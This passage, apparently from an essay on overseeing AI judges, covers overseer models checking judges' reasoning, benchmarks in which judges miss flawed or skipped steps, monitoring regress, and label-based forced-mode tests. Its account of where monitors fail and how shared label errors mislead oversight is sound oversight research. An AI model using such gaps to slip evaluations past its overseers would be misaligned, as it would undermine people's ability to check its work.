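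The comparison with AI judges is loose, because a person who expects to explain a decision can choose to think harder, whereas a reward changes the judge itself. The most useful hint probably comes from de Langhe and colleagues' distinction, which suggests that checking a judge's reasons should help most where someone can spell out what good reasoning looks like, as in mathematics, and least where quality depends on how everything fits together, as in a short story.

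### Who checks the overseer?

Reading thousands of evaluations takes people too long, so the overseer will often be another AI model. That model also has to choose how to check the evaluations, and its choice may be as poor as the judge's.

R-Align depends on two such overseers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations and then decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested it as a judge, it had the lowest mismatch rate on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%. This is partly to be expected, since it was measured against its own explanations, but they did check its decisions against people's. For training, they used a cheaper overseer, gpt-oss-120b, whose own reasons failed to match for 37.9% of its correct verdicts, hardly better than the 40.0% for the untrained judge it was supposed to improve. gpt-oss-120b may still be a decent overseer, since comparing reasons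 with a reference is easier than finding them, and its decisions mostly agreed with Gemini's.

Checking reasoning without a reference is harder. *C2-Faith* (2026) took correct chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that didn't follow or deleted some steps. AI judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at noticing that there was one, and they consistently rated incomplete reasoning as more complete than it was. An overseer with these weaknesses could easily accept an evaluation that skipped the decisive check.

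Adding a layer that monitors the judge's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose that a language model should assess a task and select a strategy before it starts, following psychological theories in which one level of the mind monitors another. They cite evidence that models which begin with a poor approach lose about 20% in accuracy and seldom recover. Their proposal, which they haven't tested, may well lead to better choices. But the monitoring step can also misjudge a task, so it would need monitoring too.

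A fixed procedure can stop the regress where trusted labels exist. In a forced-mode test, a random number generator picks the items, the judge runs in every mode, and a program counts how many verdicts match the labels, so nobody has to decide how to check each item. People still choose the categories, the list of modes and the source of the labels, but they do so once and publicly, so others can dispute their choices.

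The procedure's reliability depends on the labels. Random labeling errors do limited harm. If 10% of the labels in the medication example are wrong at random, the 16-point gap shrinks to about 13 points, but the better mode still scores higher. Errors that the raters share with the judge are much worse. If hurried raters accept the same friendly but dangerous answers as the quick mode, and make exactly the same errors, quick judging scores 100% against their labels and solving first scores 66%. Choosing the higher score would then mean choosing the mode that is actually 20 points worse. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* has a mild version of this risk, because in its main results a small language model decided whether each answer matched the reference.

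Labels also become less meaningful as tasks become more open-ended. If experts disagree about which of two research reports is better, the overseer can use a forced-mode test to find the mode that agrees with most of them, but not to determine whether they are right. A problem that nobody can yet solve or check has no labels at all. The overseer can test the judge on similar problems with known answers, but then has to assume that the judge chooses its strategy the same way on both kinds of problem.
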